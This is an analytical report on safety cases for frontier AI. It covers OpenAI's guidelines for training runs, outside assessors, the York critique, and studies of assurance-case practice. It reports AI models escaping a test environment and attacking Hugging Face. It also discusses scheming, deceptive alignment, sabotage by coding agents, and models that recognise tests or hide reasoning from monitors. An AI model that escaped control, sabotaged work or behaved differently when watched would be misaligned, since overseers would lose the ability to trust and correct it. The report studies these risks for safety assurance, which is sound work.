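| System | A model that changes during the period the claim covers | A finished version |
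| Main source of danger | The model itself, if it misbehaves or escapes | The model, and people who use it to do harm |
| Evidence | Tests of earlier checkpoints and monitoring records | Tests of the model, expert attempts to misuse it, and monitoring after release |
| Effect of a refusal | The run stops. | The model stays inside the company. |

The top claims are invented, but they show the main difficulty with training. The author has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, when all the tests are of an earlier one. The usual remedy is to claim less, for example by asking for two weeks instead of three months, and then write the next case with fresh evidence.

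Refusing to release a model also does not reduce dangers inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing at the time, so even a perfect release process would not have stopped them. OpenAI's framework covers some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight, but it describes most of its measures of this danger as exploratory.

OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. On this point its release process is stricter than much of the work on the Nimrod safety case, where the ministry's team did the opposite and marked the unclassified hazard H73 "tolerable".

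Safety engineers would normally expect one argument to cover both stages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as running "from development through to post-deployment". Whether AI companies' arguments meet the standards of safety engineering is a separate dispute.

### Reviewers with the same employer

The dissent author comes from another team but is not clearly independent. Everyone the procedure names as an author or reviewer works for OpenAI, and the dissent author's career may depend on leaders who want the run to go ahead.

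One of the vetoes is weaker than it looks. The heads and vice-presidents of research are among those accountable for training runs, and a head or vice-president of research also reviews the case. OpenAI may choose a different person for each role. If it doesn't, a leader will judge a case they are responsible for, much as the Ministry of Defence's team did with the Nimrod.

Three vetoes are still better than one if the reviewers judge independently. If each has a 70 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same documents, and the documents don't reveal the flaw, adding more reviewers makes no difference.

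Months before OpenAI's models escaped, two employees emailed top executives to say that security was inadequate, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. A dissent report would at least have forced the training team to reply in writing, though no one would have had to delay a release.

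OpenAI has also broken up the central team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The argument for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The change should bring more knowledge of the system into each safety case, but it may make it harder to find a dissent author who understands the risk and doesn't belong to the team.

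The Safety and Security Committee is further from the training team. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, and would oversee safety in development and deployment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that safety and security is the one narrow area where OpenAI's nonprofit kept total control, after state attorneys general secured commitments from the company. This gives the committee some standing to object, but the September guidelines give it access to the case and leave the vetoes over a run to managers.

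### The dismissals

Within days of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she could see it only because the IT department had failed to remove access she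 no longer needed.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. Either way, the effect on other staff matters for the safety case. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so. But if they are right, dissent authors will be tempted to raise only the doubts they feel safe raising, and readers of the report would have no way to tell.

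The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to back away from outside auditors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

### Outside assessors

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

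| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
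| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's part looks most like the review of a safety case, because it will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
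- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a long record without any visible attempt would not show that it had made none. A reviewer should start with the fourth claim and give the others little weight until it is well supported.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without its evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation has the right to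 explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers should at least know that something is missing.

Unlike the tests that BadgeApp's developers cite, which anyone can run, a test on an unreleased checkpoint can be repeated only by people to whom OpenAI gives access. Everyone else has to trust the few who had it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. The restrictions matter most for finding hazards that nobody has listed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of existing alignment tests. A team assigned to that review could do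 excellent work and still miss a danger elsewhere in the company.

People who do this work also move between the same few organisations. Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) before joining OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### The 2024 proposal and what followed

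The idea of safety cases for these models was about two years old by then. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies set up processes for writing and reviewing safety cases, and share what they learned. It also recommended that governments support research, help outside reviewers get established, consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules, and encourage companies to share their cases.

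*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) soon showed how to structure a case about a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. It used an "inability argument", meaning that the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm. Such an argument is fairly easy to test, but it stops working as models improve. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly have used it for its newest models. Its guidelines focus instead on how the company trains, contains and monitors a model that might be capable of harm, and a case built on those measures is much harder to argue.

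Companies have published more safety policies than safety cases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A policy sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous, while a safety case has to argue that a particular model is safe enough now.

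California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical first step and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which illustrates the shortage of independent people.

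In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work out good practice with developers and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. A British regulator therefore has much less power over a training run than over an oil platform.

Some critics think the whole approach is premature. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. One of his two main objections is that the scheme blocks only dangerous releases, although a company can also do harm in other ways, such as letting someone steal its methods. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply before and during training.

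His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to say yes, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The executives who wanted tests finished in time for a release were applying that kind of pressure.

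Westover would prefer simple limits for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could enforce that by checking the age of each model in the researchers' usage records. But the ban would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and the wait would not make a dangerous model safe.

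## The dispute between safety engineers and AI developers over safety cases

Westover doubts that anyone can yet argue convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Some safety engineers complain instead that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York make this complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in July 2026.

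Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents from the AI side. Most are proposals, sketches and templates by researchers at AI companies, AISI and independent institutes, and two are company policies. There were hardly any finished safety cases to examine, so the York critique is about plans for them.

### The charge

The critique begins with the reason AI researchers give for using safety cases at all:

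1. Dangerous industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases.
2. Those industries have techniques that would also work for AI.
3. AI developers should therefore use safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues accept this reasoning but add that if AI developers don't adopt the techniques, the record of the older industries gives no reason to trust the result. A company could still publish its evidence for releasing a model, but it would need another justification for doing so.

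They then compare what safety engineers expect with what they found:

| Safety engineering | AI proposals, according to the York critique |
|---|---|
| Work on the case starts with development and ends when the system is retired. | The case supports a decision to release a finished model and covers earlier choices only briefly. |
| The team identifies hazards, reduces each risk and records who accepted the remainder. | The work concentrates on catastrophes and on the abilities that could cause them. |
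| An argument explains why the evidence supports each claim. | Evidence sometimes appears directly under a claim, with no argument. |
| The case changes along with the system. | One proposal would turn arguments into fixed standards. |

The most important disagreement is about when safety decisions should be made. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues focus on decisions to deploy a model, though they say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues object that this makes a model "safe" only in the sense that its developer has found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. The equivalent for AI would include filtering the training data, or deciding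 before development whether to build a model whose reasoning would be harder to read.

A team that starts its safety case just before release can add safeguards or decide not to release the model, but it can't easily change what the model learned. Hawkins gave the same reason for starting the infusion pump's safety case early. OpenAI's September guidelines, which require a safety case before and during training, partly address this objection.

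Feakins and colleagues also think an organisation's culture matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand. They disagree with AISI researchers who imply that arguments about culture suit only less capable systems. The Nimrod example supports their view, because nobody acted on a hazard that the documents listed as open.

One of their smaller criticisms is that an AI safety case template puts evidence directly under the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them. CAE (Claims, Arguments, Evidence) lets a writer leave out the argument when the step is obvious, but the step from some test results to "no risk" is not obvious.

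Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection is less convincing than their others, because the history doesn't show that a second document arguing the other side would be useless. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose.

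### Weapons knowledge and hidden aims

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case around two hazardous events. In one, a model gives users knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the other, called deceptive alignment, a model hides aims that its makers did not intend.

The risk assessment comes before the argument. A safety engineer first tries to remove a hazard completely, and reduces the risk only if that is impossible. For weapons knowledge, the York example goes like this:

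1. The model learned the knowledge from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every trace.
2. Developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect.
3. They add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. The risk owner, the person responsible for what remains, decides whether to accept it.

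Feakins and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but they estimate neither in this example. The only risk they describe the owner accepting is that training on ratings makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The owner also has to decide whether the remaining chance of a harmful answer is acceptable, and would need an estimate to do so.

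The argument is written in GSN. Its top claim is a template with three blanks: "{Frontier AI system} does not lead to {catastrophic impact} in {operational context}". The claims under it are that the weapons capability and the risk of deceptive alignment are each "sufficiently controlled". Each of these claims depends on controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. The diagram also has a place for reasons to believe the list of hazardous events is complete.

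*Clear, Compelling Arguments* leaves the numbers blank. The table paraphrases some of the claims and evidence at the bottom of the diagram:

| Hazardous event | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Steps taken before training limit what the model can reveal. | X% fewer harmful outputs than earlier models after filtering the data |
| Weapons knowledge | Checks on users keep malicious people out. | Records of who can use and modify the model |
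| Weapons knowledge | Monitoring after deployment detects harmful output. | An X% control rate |
| Deceptive alignment | Training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful to its actual reasoning. | An X% increase in faithfulness |
| Deceptive alignment | Study of the model's internal workings improved understanding of whether it recognises tests. | Signs of recognition in under X% of examples |
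| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after deployment detects unfaithful reasoning. | X% accuracy compared with human evaluators |

This structure has advantages over a set of tests at release. If a user gets around the model's training, the checks on users and the monitoring may still prevent harm. A reviewer can also see which controls depend on which evidence.

Filling in the blanks would not complete the argument, however. Even after a 90 percent reduction, there might still be too many harmful outputs, and the diagram includes no claim about what value of X would be enough. The claim about recognising tests has another problem, because establishing it would improve understanding of the risk but not reduce the risk. Hawkins would put this claim in a confidence argument, where it would be useful because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it.

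The definition of deceptive alignment is also unsettled. The diagram includes two alternatives, one by Apollo Research and one by the researcher Evan Hubinger. An author has to choose one before collecting evidence, because the definition determines which behaviour counts as deceptive alignment.

Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that if there were even a tiny chance that a model would destroy humanity, the severity would seem infinite. They suggest using the ALARP principle to solve this problem, but ALARP weighs cost against harm. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to it, so the company would have to keep adding safety measures forever.

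A limit on probability avoids this problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes such a limit in an illustrative case, where the risk is unacceptable if the model's yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more.

### Three kinds of argument about a model

AI researchers have mostly proposed three kinds of argument, and each needs different evidence.

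| Argument | Central claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. | Failure on tasks that represent the steps towards the harm, in tests that let the model do its best |
| Safeguards, or control | Protective measures would stop the harm. | Determined attempts to defeat the measures, with records of what they caught and how quickly |
| Alignment | The model could cause the harm but wouldn't. | Reasons to believe that training produced the intended aims and that these will last |

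In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline an inability argument for cyber attacks, which claims that an AI system isn't capable enough to cause harm through them. They start with risk models, which describe how the system could lead to harm. They then derive "proxy tasks" from the risk models, decide how to test the system on them, and connect the results to that claim. The argument fails if the risk models omit a route to harm, if the tasks are harder than the real attack, or if the testers don't get the system's best performance.

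A model's abilities can also improve after release, as users find better prompts and connect it to better tools. The illustrative case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* therefore allows for a year of such progress and some further training. When this allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case. This is a simple form of the maintenance that Feakins and colleagues want.

The weakest step in that case is the inference from the test results to the yearly limit of one in ten million. Experts choose "red lines", abilities that the model must not have, and testers check that it doesn't have them. No test can measure a yearly probability that small, so the argument depends on the experts' judgement that a model without those abilities keeps the risk below the limit.

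An alignment argument is harder because it is about what a model would choose to do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose training a model through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Their argument has four main claims:

- The model has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game implies that the model is mostly honest.
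- It won't become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Developers could test the claim about skill directly. The link from skill to honesty is much less certain, because a model might learn to win with arguments that are persuasive but false. Because of the last claim, the argument can't be used in any setting where a single error could be disastrous. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say researchers would have to solve several open problems before the argument could be compelling.

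Their sketch includes decisions made during training and checks during use, so the York criticism doesn't fit it well. Feakins and colleagues cite debate as a possible control in their own example.

Apollo Research identified another gap in 2024, in *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*. "Scheming" means secretly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o1-preview model was capable of basic scheming, but people could monitor the scheming because it was visible in the model's output. If a later model schemed without leaving readable signs, a safety case would need techniques for detecting this inside the model, which Apollo Research did not think were ready.

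### When the model passes every test

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a general-purpose AI agent to write some of the robots' code, but the agent might scheme, for example by sabotaging the code.

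In a made-up example, the agent's developer gives it 1,000 coding tasks and finds no sabotage. If the agent sabotaged one task in 10,000, it would have about a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Customers who gave it a million tasks could expect about 100 acts of sabotage. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says that thinking about safety cases made him notice this kind of problem, which is too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

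More tests would help, because a sabotage rate of one in 10,000 would be hard to believe if the agent completed 30,000 tasks without sabotage. But this holds only if the tests resemble customers' work and the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent that recognised tests could pass all 30,000 and then sabotage a real robot.

The developer therefore needs separate evidence for both assumptions, and RobotCorp needs an argument about what happens if sabotage occurs anyway. Barrett and colleagues raise the problem of code in shipped products, since switching off the agent wouldn't remove its code from robots already in use.

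### A model with no single use

AI developers can reply that the comparison with an aircraft engine is unfair. The engine has one job, and its designers know roughly the conditions in which it will operate. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a frontier model will often be released to many people, who can use it in open-ended ways.

The York example has the same difficulty. Feakins and colleagues suggest two possible contexts for their top claim: a critical transport system and a public service that other software can connect to. Each would need a largely different list of hazards. A train controller might cause a collision, whereas users of the public service could ask the model for almost anything.

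Developers have dealt with this by specifying the harm instead of the use. They choose a few catastrophes and argue that no use of the model will lead to them. This is a sensible way to make the task manageable, and the top claim in the York example also specifies the harm.

The drawback is that the case can leave out smaller harms. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. In ordinary safety engineering, engineers would enter such a goal in the hazard log regardless of the damage and record in the assessment how severe the harm could be.

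Another solution is to divide the work. Barrett and colleagues say that customers such as RobotCorp would benefit from a "component" safety case, in which the model's developer argues about the model alone. The customer could then build on that case with an argument about its own product. Software makers and hospitals already divide the work this way for health software in England. Barrett and colleagues started from a possible component case about scheming that Google DeepMind had published, but found that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases to customers. The developer of a general-purpose model can't write the whole argument, but it is still responsible for its own part.

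### Failures that nobody can predict

The developers have a better reply to the demand that they design safety in from the start, which is that they can't predict the effects of their design choices as well as engineers can. An engineer knows how the shape of a turbine blade affects its strength, but a developer who removes weapons data from a training set has to train the model and test it to find out what difference this made. The York example also relies on test results, since its evidence about data filtering comes from comparing the finished model's outputs with those of earlier models.

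Careful design and testing are therefore less distinct for AI than for aircraft. Design decisions still matter, because filtering the training data might prevent harm even if another safeguard fails. But when developers don't know how a decision changes the model, a record of the decision is poor evidence of safety without a test.

Standard methods such as fault trees also assume that engineers can list the ways a part may fail, and that it fails in the same way whether or not it is being inspected. A deceptively aligned model might behave better during an inspection, unlike a kettle's temperature sensor. This makes the problem closer to security, where an opponent adapts to the defences. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically kept safety and security cases separate. Keeping them separate is hard when the hazards are people seeking weapons and a model working against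 its makers.

Feakins and colleagues accept part of this reply. They expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier models, and doubt that mathematical proof is feasible for such large networks. But they also recommend several practices that don't require anyone to understand the model's internal workings, such as keeping a hazard log, naming a risk owner and recording which measures the developer rejected.

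### The boundary problem

Austin Long, a doctoral student who works among York's safety engineers, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that anyone who applies safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. It is therefore unclear how to use the methods on such systems, or whether they work.

Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too small, the case leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. Engineers then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider only harm from its intended use.

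An AI agent makes each of these steps harder. Its developer has to decide whether the system includes the tools the agent uses, the programs it writes and any copies of itself that it starts. An infusion pump stays inside the boundary its engineers draw, but OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A safety case that treated the test environment as the whole system could have left out the organisations the models attacked.

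Limiting a safety case to intended use, as is usual, doesn't work well either. Few developers intend their models to help people make weapons, so such a case would leave out half of the York example.

Long also notes that definitions of harm vary. A kettle harms people mainly through burns and electric shocks, but a model that advises millions of people could also cause psychological harm. Feakins and colleagues say that safety engineers increasingly consider such harm, and they ask who should decide which harms to include. That question is partly political, and more research won't settle it. A claim about hidden aims, however, raises a scientific question, because developers have to say what it means for a trained network to have an aim and how anyone could detect it.

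Long says these are the problems studied in agent foundations, a field of theoretical research on the nature of agents and intelligence. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* gives the example of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that different minds tend to form the same general concepts when they learn about the world. If it is true, developers might be able to find inside a model a concept of harm that matches the human one. But this kind of basic research can take many years, which is too long for a company deciding about next month's training run.

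Engineers have often managed without a complete theory. The FDA and Hawkins drew different boundaries for infusion pumps, and both are useful. A developer could probably draw a useful boundary for a model that only answers questions inside a hospital's record system. Long's objection is much stronger for an agent that can act in places its developers did not expect.

### Where the two sides agree

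The two sides have more in common than the York critique suggests. Both take their definition of a safety case from the same 2007 British defence standard, want monitoring to continue after deployment, and think frontier AI needs better standards and more research. Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to examine each part of a system separately and then look for dangerous interactions between the parts. A Nimrod reviewer who had done this might have noticed the danger that the refuelling valve and the hot duct posed together.

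Neither side thinks passing a company's own tests is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says a developer must also explain why a model below the thresholds in its safety policy is safe enough. Both sides also worry about bias. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking researchers to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning.

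They also agree that important knowledge is missing. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazards a frontier AI case should cover. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities. It also says a reviewer should assume a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A reviewer who applied this rule today would have to reject the safety case for a model with such capabilities, however carefully the developer had followed York's method.

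Barrett and colleagues suggest that the people deciding whether to release a model could treat a lack of understanding as useful information, by recording what nobody understands about the model and whether that matters for the decision. At RobotCorp, they might then let the agent write the company's website but keep it away from the code that moves the robots.

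## Surveys and trials of people writing safety cases

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the methods of safety engineering, but very little research has measured how well specialists or programmers use those methods. Most researchers have asked experienced people for their opinions. A few have followed a single project or tested students.

### What practitioners report

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed nine of them for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Two were software developers, two were safety analysts, two assessed systems for a US federal agency, and three were researchers. All nine had worked on safety-critical systems for at least six years. After the interviews, the participants rated the benefits of assurance cases from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

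| Benefit | People who raised it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and assessors communicate better. | 7 | 3.86 |
| The team thinks more rigorously about safety. | 3 | 3.86 |
| A maker can argue for a new kind of system before regulations exist. | 2 | 3.71 |
| The diagrams are easy to understand. | 4 | 3.14 |

Both developers were among the three people who said that writing a case made them think harder. The ratings are weak evidence. Every average is a whole number divided by seven, so probably only seven of the nine people returned the survey, and the gap between 3.86 and 3.71 is a one-point difference in one person's rating.

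The participants rated large cases as the greatest difficulty, because people get lost in them. The second greatest was keeping a case up to date when the software changes, which Codethink's team also found hard, and the third was the skill needed to write one. Participants found the diagrams easy to read but said that writing a convincing argument takes considerable experience. Newcomers struggle to get that experience because companies rarely publish their cases.

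Participants complained that commercial tools handled large cases poorly or suited only one narrow field, and three used tools their own organisations had built. But the two federal assessors usually found a case easier to review if the maker had used a tool.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) is a newer study, based on interviews with 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, so most were probably specialists. All 19 had relied on review, and 12 had used defeaters. One participant said their organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of its product when it first looked for defeaters, and that it then found about 25 new problems, roughly half of them hard to fix. This is the most direct evidence in either survey that a particular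 technique finds faults, but it is one person's recollection.

Only two of the 19 had calculated a numerical confidence score for a real system, and 13 disliked such scores. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", which is similar to Derek Jones's complaint about Codethink's method. Thirteen named extra work as an obstacle to checking confidence, and 12 named poor guidance. One pointed out that ordinary software engineering courses don't usually cover assurance cases.

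Seventeen participants said that checking confidence had helped their projects, but only six had used the results to help decide whether to deploy a system. The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts and excluded people who had never worked on an assurance case, so the sample left out anyone who had looked at the method and rejected it.

Diemert and colleagues compare their results with five earlier surveys, including the one by Cheng and colleagues. The six surveys together reached at most 152 people over 16 years. In 2012, a survey of 52 practitioners found that few used diagrams or other structured notations. By 2024, 17 of the 19 people in Diemert and colleagues' survey had used one. Practice may have changed, but the researchers recruited such different people that we can't tell from these figures by how much.

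### An online service for programming classes

Kuramitsu (2015), in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, followed four people who shared an assurance case for Aspen, an unregulated website where university students do programming exercises. The four were a programmer, an operator with more than ten years' experience of running web services, an instructor who taught with Aspen, and Kuramitsu himself as the owner. Kuramitsu (2016), in *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation*, explains that he chose people from separate organisations so that each would have a reason to challenge the others' claims.

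Assurance cases were new to the participants. After about an hour's lecture on GSN, none had difficulty reading the diagrams. They revised the case 40 times during the two-year project, and it grew from 4 elements to 134. Kuramitsu called objections "risks" to make people more willing to raise them.

The operator raised nine objections to the programmer's claims. For example, the programmer had claimed that students' work would never be lost because Aspen stored it in Git. The operator pointed out that the disk could fail. There was no time to change the storage, so the operator agreed to make regular backups while running the service.

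The instructor and Kuramitsu gave the operator's own claims a much easier review because they didn't know enough about running servers to question them. They asked only for a help desk. Then the server went down during a class. The operator suspected a bug, and the programmer found some that looked relevant. Three weeks later, the operator discovered that the real cause was too much traffic.

The case had included an untested claim that the operator could add server capacity as demand grew. The only evidence for another claim, that the operator could detect excess traffic, was that a monitoring tool had been installed. The deeper mistake was an assumption attached to the top claim, that 100 students would work at home with at most five connected at once. A class instead brought 40 students online together. The instructor was best placed to notice this but evidently did not.

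The written case was useful to the instructor after the failure. The operator wanted her to stop students from connecting at the same time, but she could point to the claim about capacity and ask for more servers, which the operator eventually provided.

Kuramitsu says that training was not a significant cost and that evidence was the most expensive part, but gives no figures for hours or money. The programmer had run the usual functional tests on Aspen, but these provided little evidence about whether it would stay available or keep its data. Much of the programmer's first evidence was other people's experience reports from the internet.

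He also had no similar service without a safety case to compare Aspen with, so he can't say how much more reliable Aspen became. The number of elements would have grown just as fast if nobody had discovered the false assumption, yet he treats that growth as a sign of quality.

### A case for brain-imaging software

In *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases*, Smith, Sayari Nejad and Wassyng (2019) wrote an assurance case for 3dfim+, a program of about 1,700 lines of code that other people had built. It measures how closely the activity in each small part of a brain scan follows a pattern the user expects. The three were software researchers at McMaster University in Canada and knew little about brain imaging when they started.

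Their top claim was that 3dfim+ gives correct results when people use it as intended. Under it they put four claims:

- The requirements document is good enough to judge the program against.
- The program meets those requirements.
- The document identifies the assumptions behind the calculations, as far as possible.
- The user's data satisfy those assumptions.

The researchers wrote a new requirements document and repeated the calculations in separate software. The results matched, so they found no errors in the program's output, but they found three other problems.

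| Problem | How the researchers came across it |
|---|---|
| The manual only partly explained the coordinate system for the scans. | Their test results disagreed with the program's until they worked out the convention. |
| The manual didn't explain how the program ranks tied values. | They needed an exact definition for the requirements document and had to read the code. |
| The program doesn't warn users that their data must suit its statistical model. | They had to argue that the user's data would be valid. |

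Such details matter, for example, when the program ranks tied values. For the values 10, 20, 20 and 30, it gives the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, but another common method gives 1, 2, 2 and 4. Someone who checked the program with the other method could get a different correlation and suspect a bug.

Of the three problems, only the missing warning was clearly found by writing the argument. Careful testing and a good requirements document would have exposed the other two without an assurance case. Smith and colleagues think they probably would not have asked how users know their data are valid if the argument hadn't required it. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by examining 3dfim+ for the same length of time without writing a case.

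They don't report how much work the case took in total. Getting the two sets of results to agree took a "considerable" amount of time because of the undocumented coordinates, and an early version of the case formed part of Sayari Nejad's master's thesis. That suggests a lot of work for a program of 1,700 lines, although other teams could reuse much of the argument. One outside expert in medical imaging reviewed the requirements document, which led to only small changes.

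### Security cases inside companies

Researchers have also studied companies that have to produce such arguments. Mohamad's doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023, posted online in 2025), begins with a workshop at a large vehicle maker. Three groups of four employees suggested uses for a security case, and ten security experts each picked the five most valuable. Mohamad then interviewed people in relevant jobs, including a senior lawyer.

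He also helped run seven focus groups in six companies. Each team tended to manage its own security evidence, without a company-wide system, and the problems were more organisational than technical. Cheng and colleagues' participants put more blame on poor tools. Both explanations may be right, but a better drawing tool wouldn't help an author find another team's test results.

Mohamad and his colleagues developed CASCADE, a method for building security cases. Security experts at a vehicle maker judged that it would fit the company's way of working, but their approval is not evidence that CASCADE makes a vehicle harder to attack. In a separate exercise, two researchers independently matched the car industry's cybersecurity standard to the parts of CASCADE. They agreed on 71 percent of the matches before discussing the rest, so a programmer doing this alone should probably ask a colleague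 to check the work.

People who write safety cases may also find risks they have no power to remove. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023), Liberati, Martin and colleagues studied a programme in which hospitals tried safety cases. Even hospital boards could not control some hazards. For other hazards, senior leaders had to choose between fixing a risk identified by a safety case and fixing a problem that had already harmed patients.

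### Experiments on notation and training

Few controlled experiments have tested safety arguments, and the closest studies mostly test other kinds of diagram or ask users what they prefer. In *Metamodel Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, Selviandro tested a new notation on novices and experienced users, and the experienced users found it more intuitive than an existing notation.

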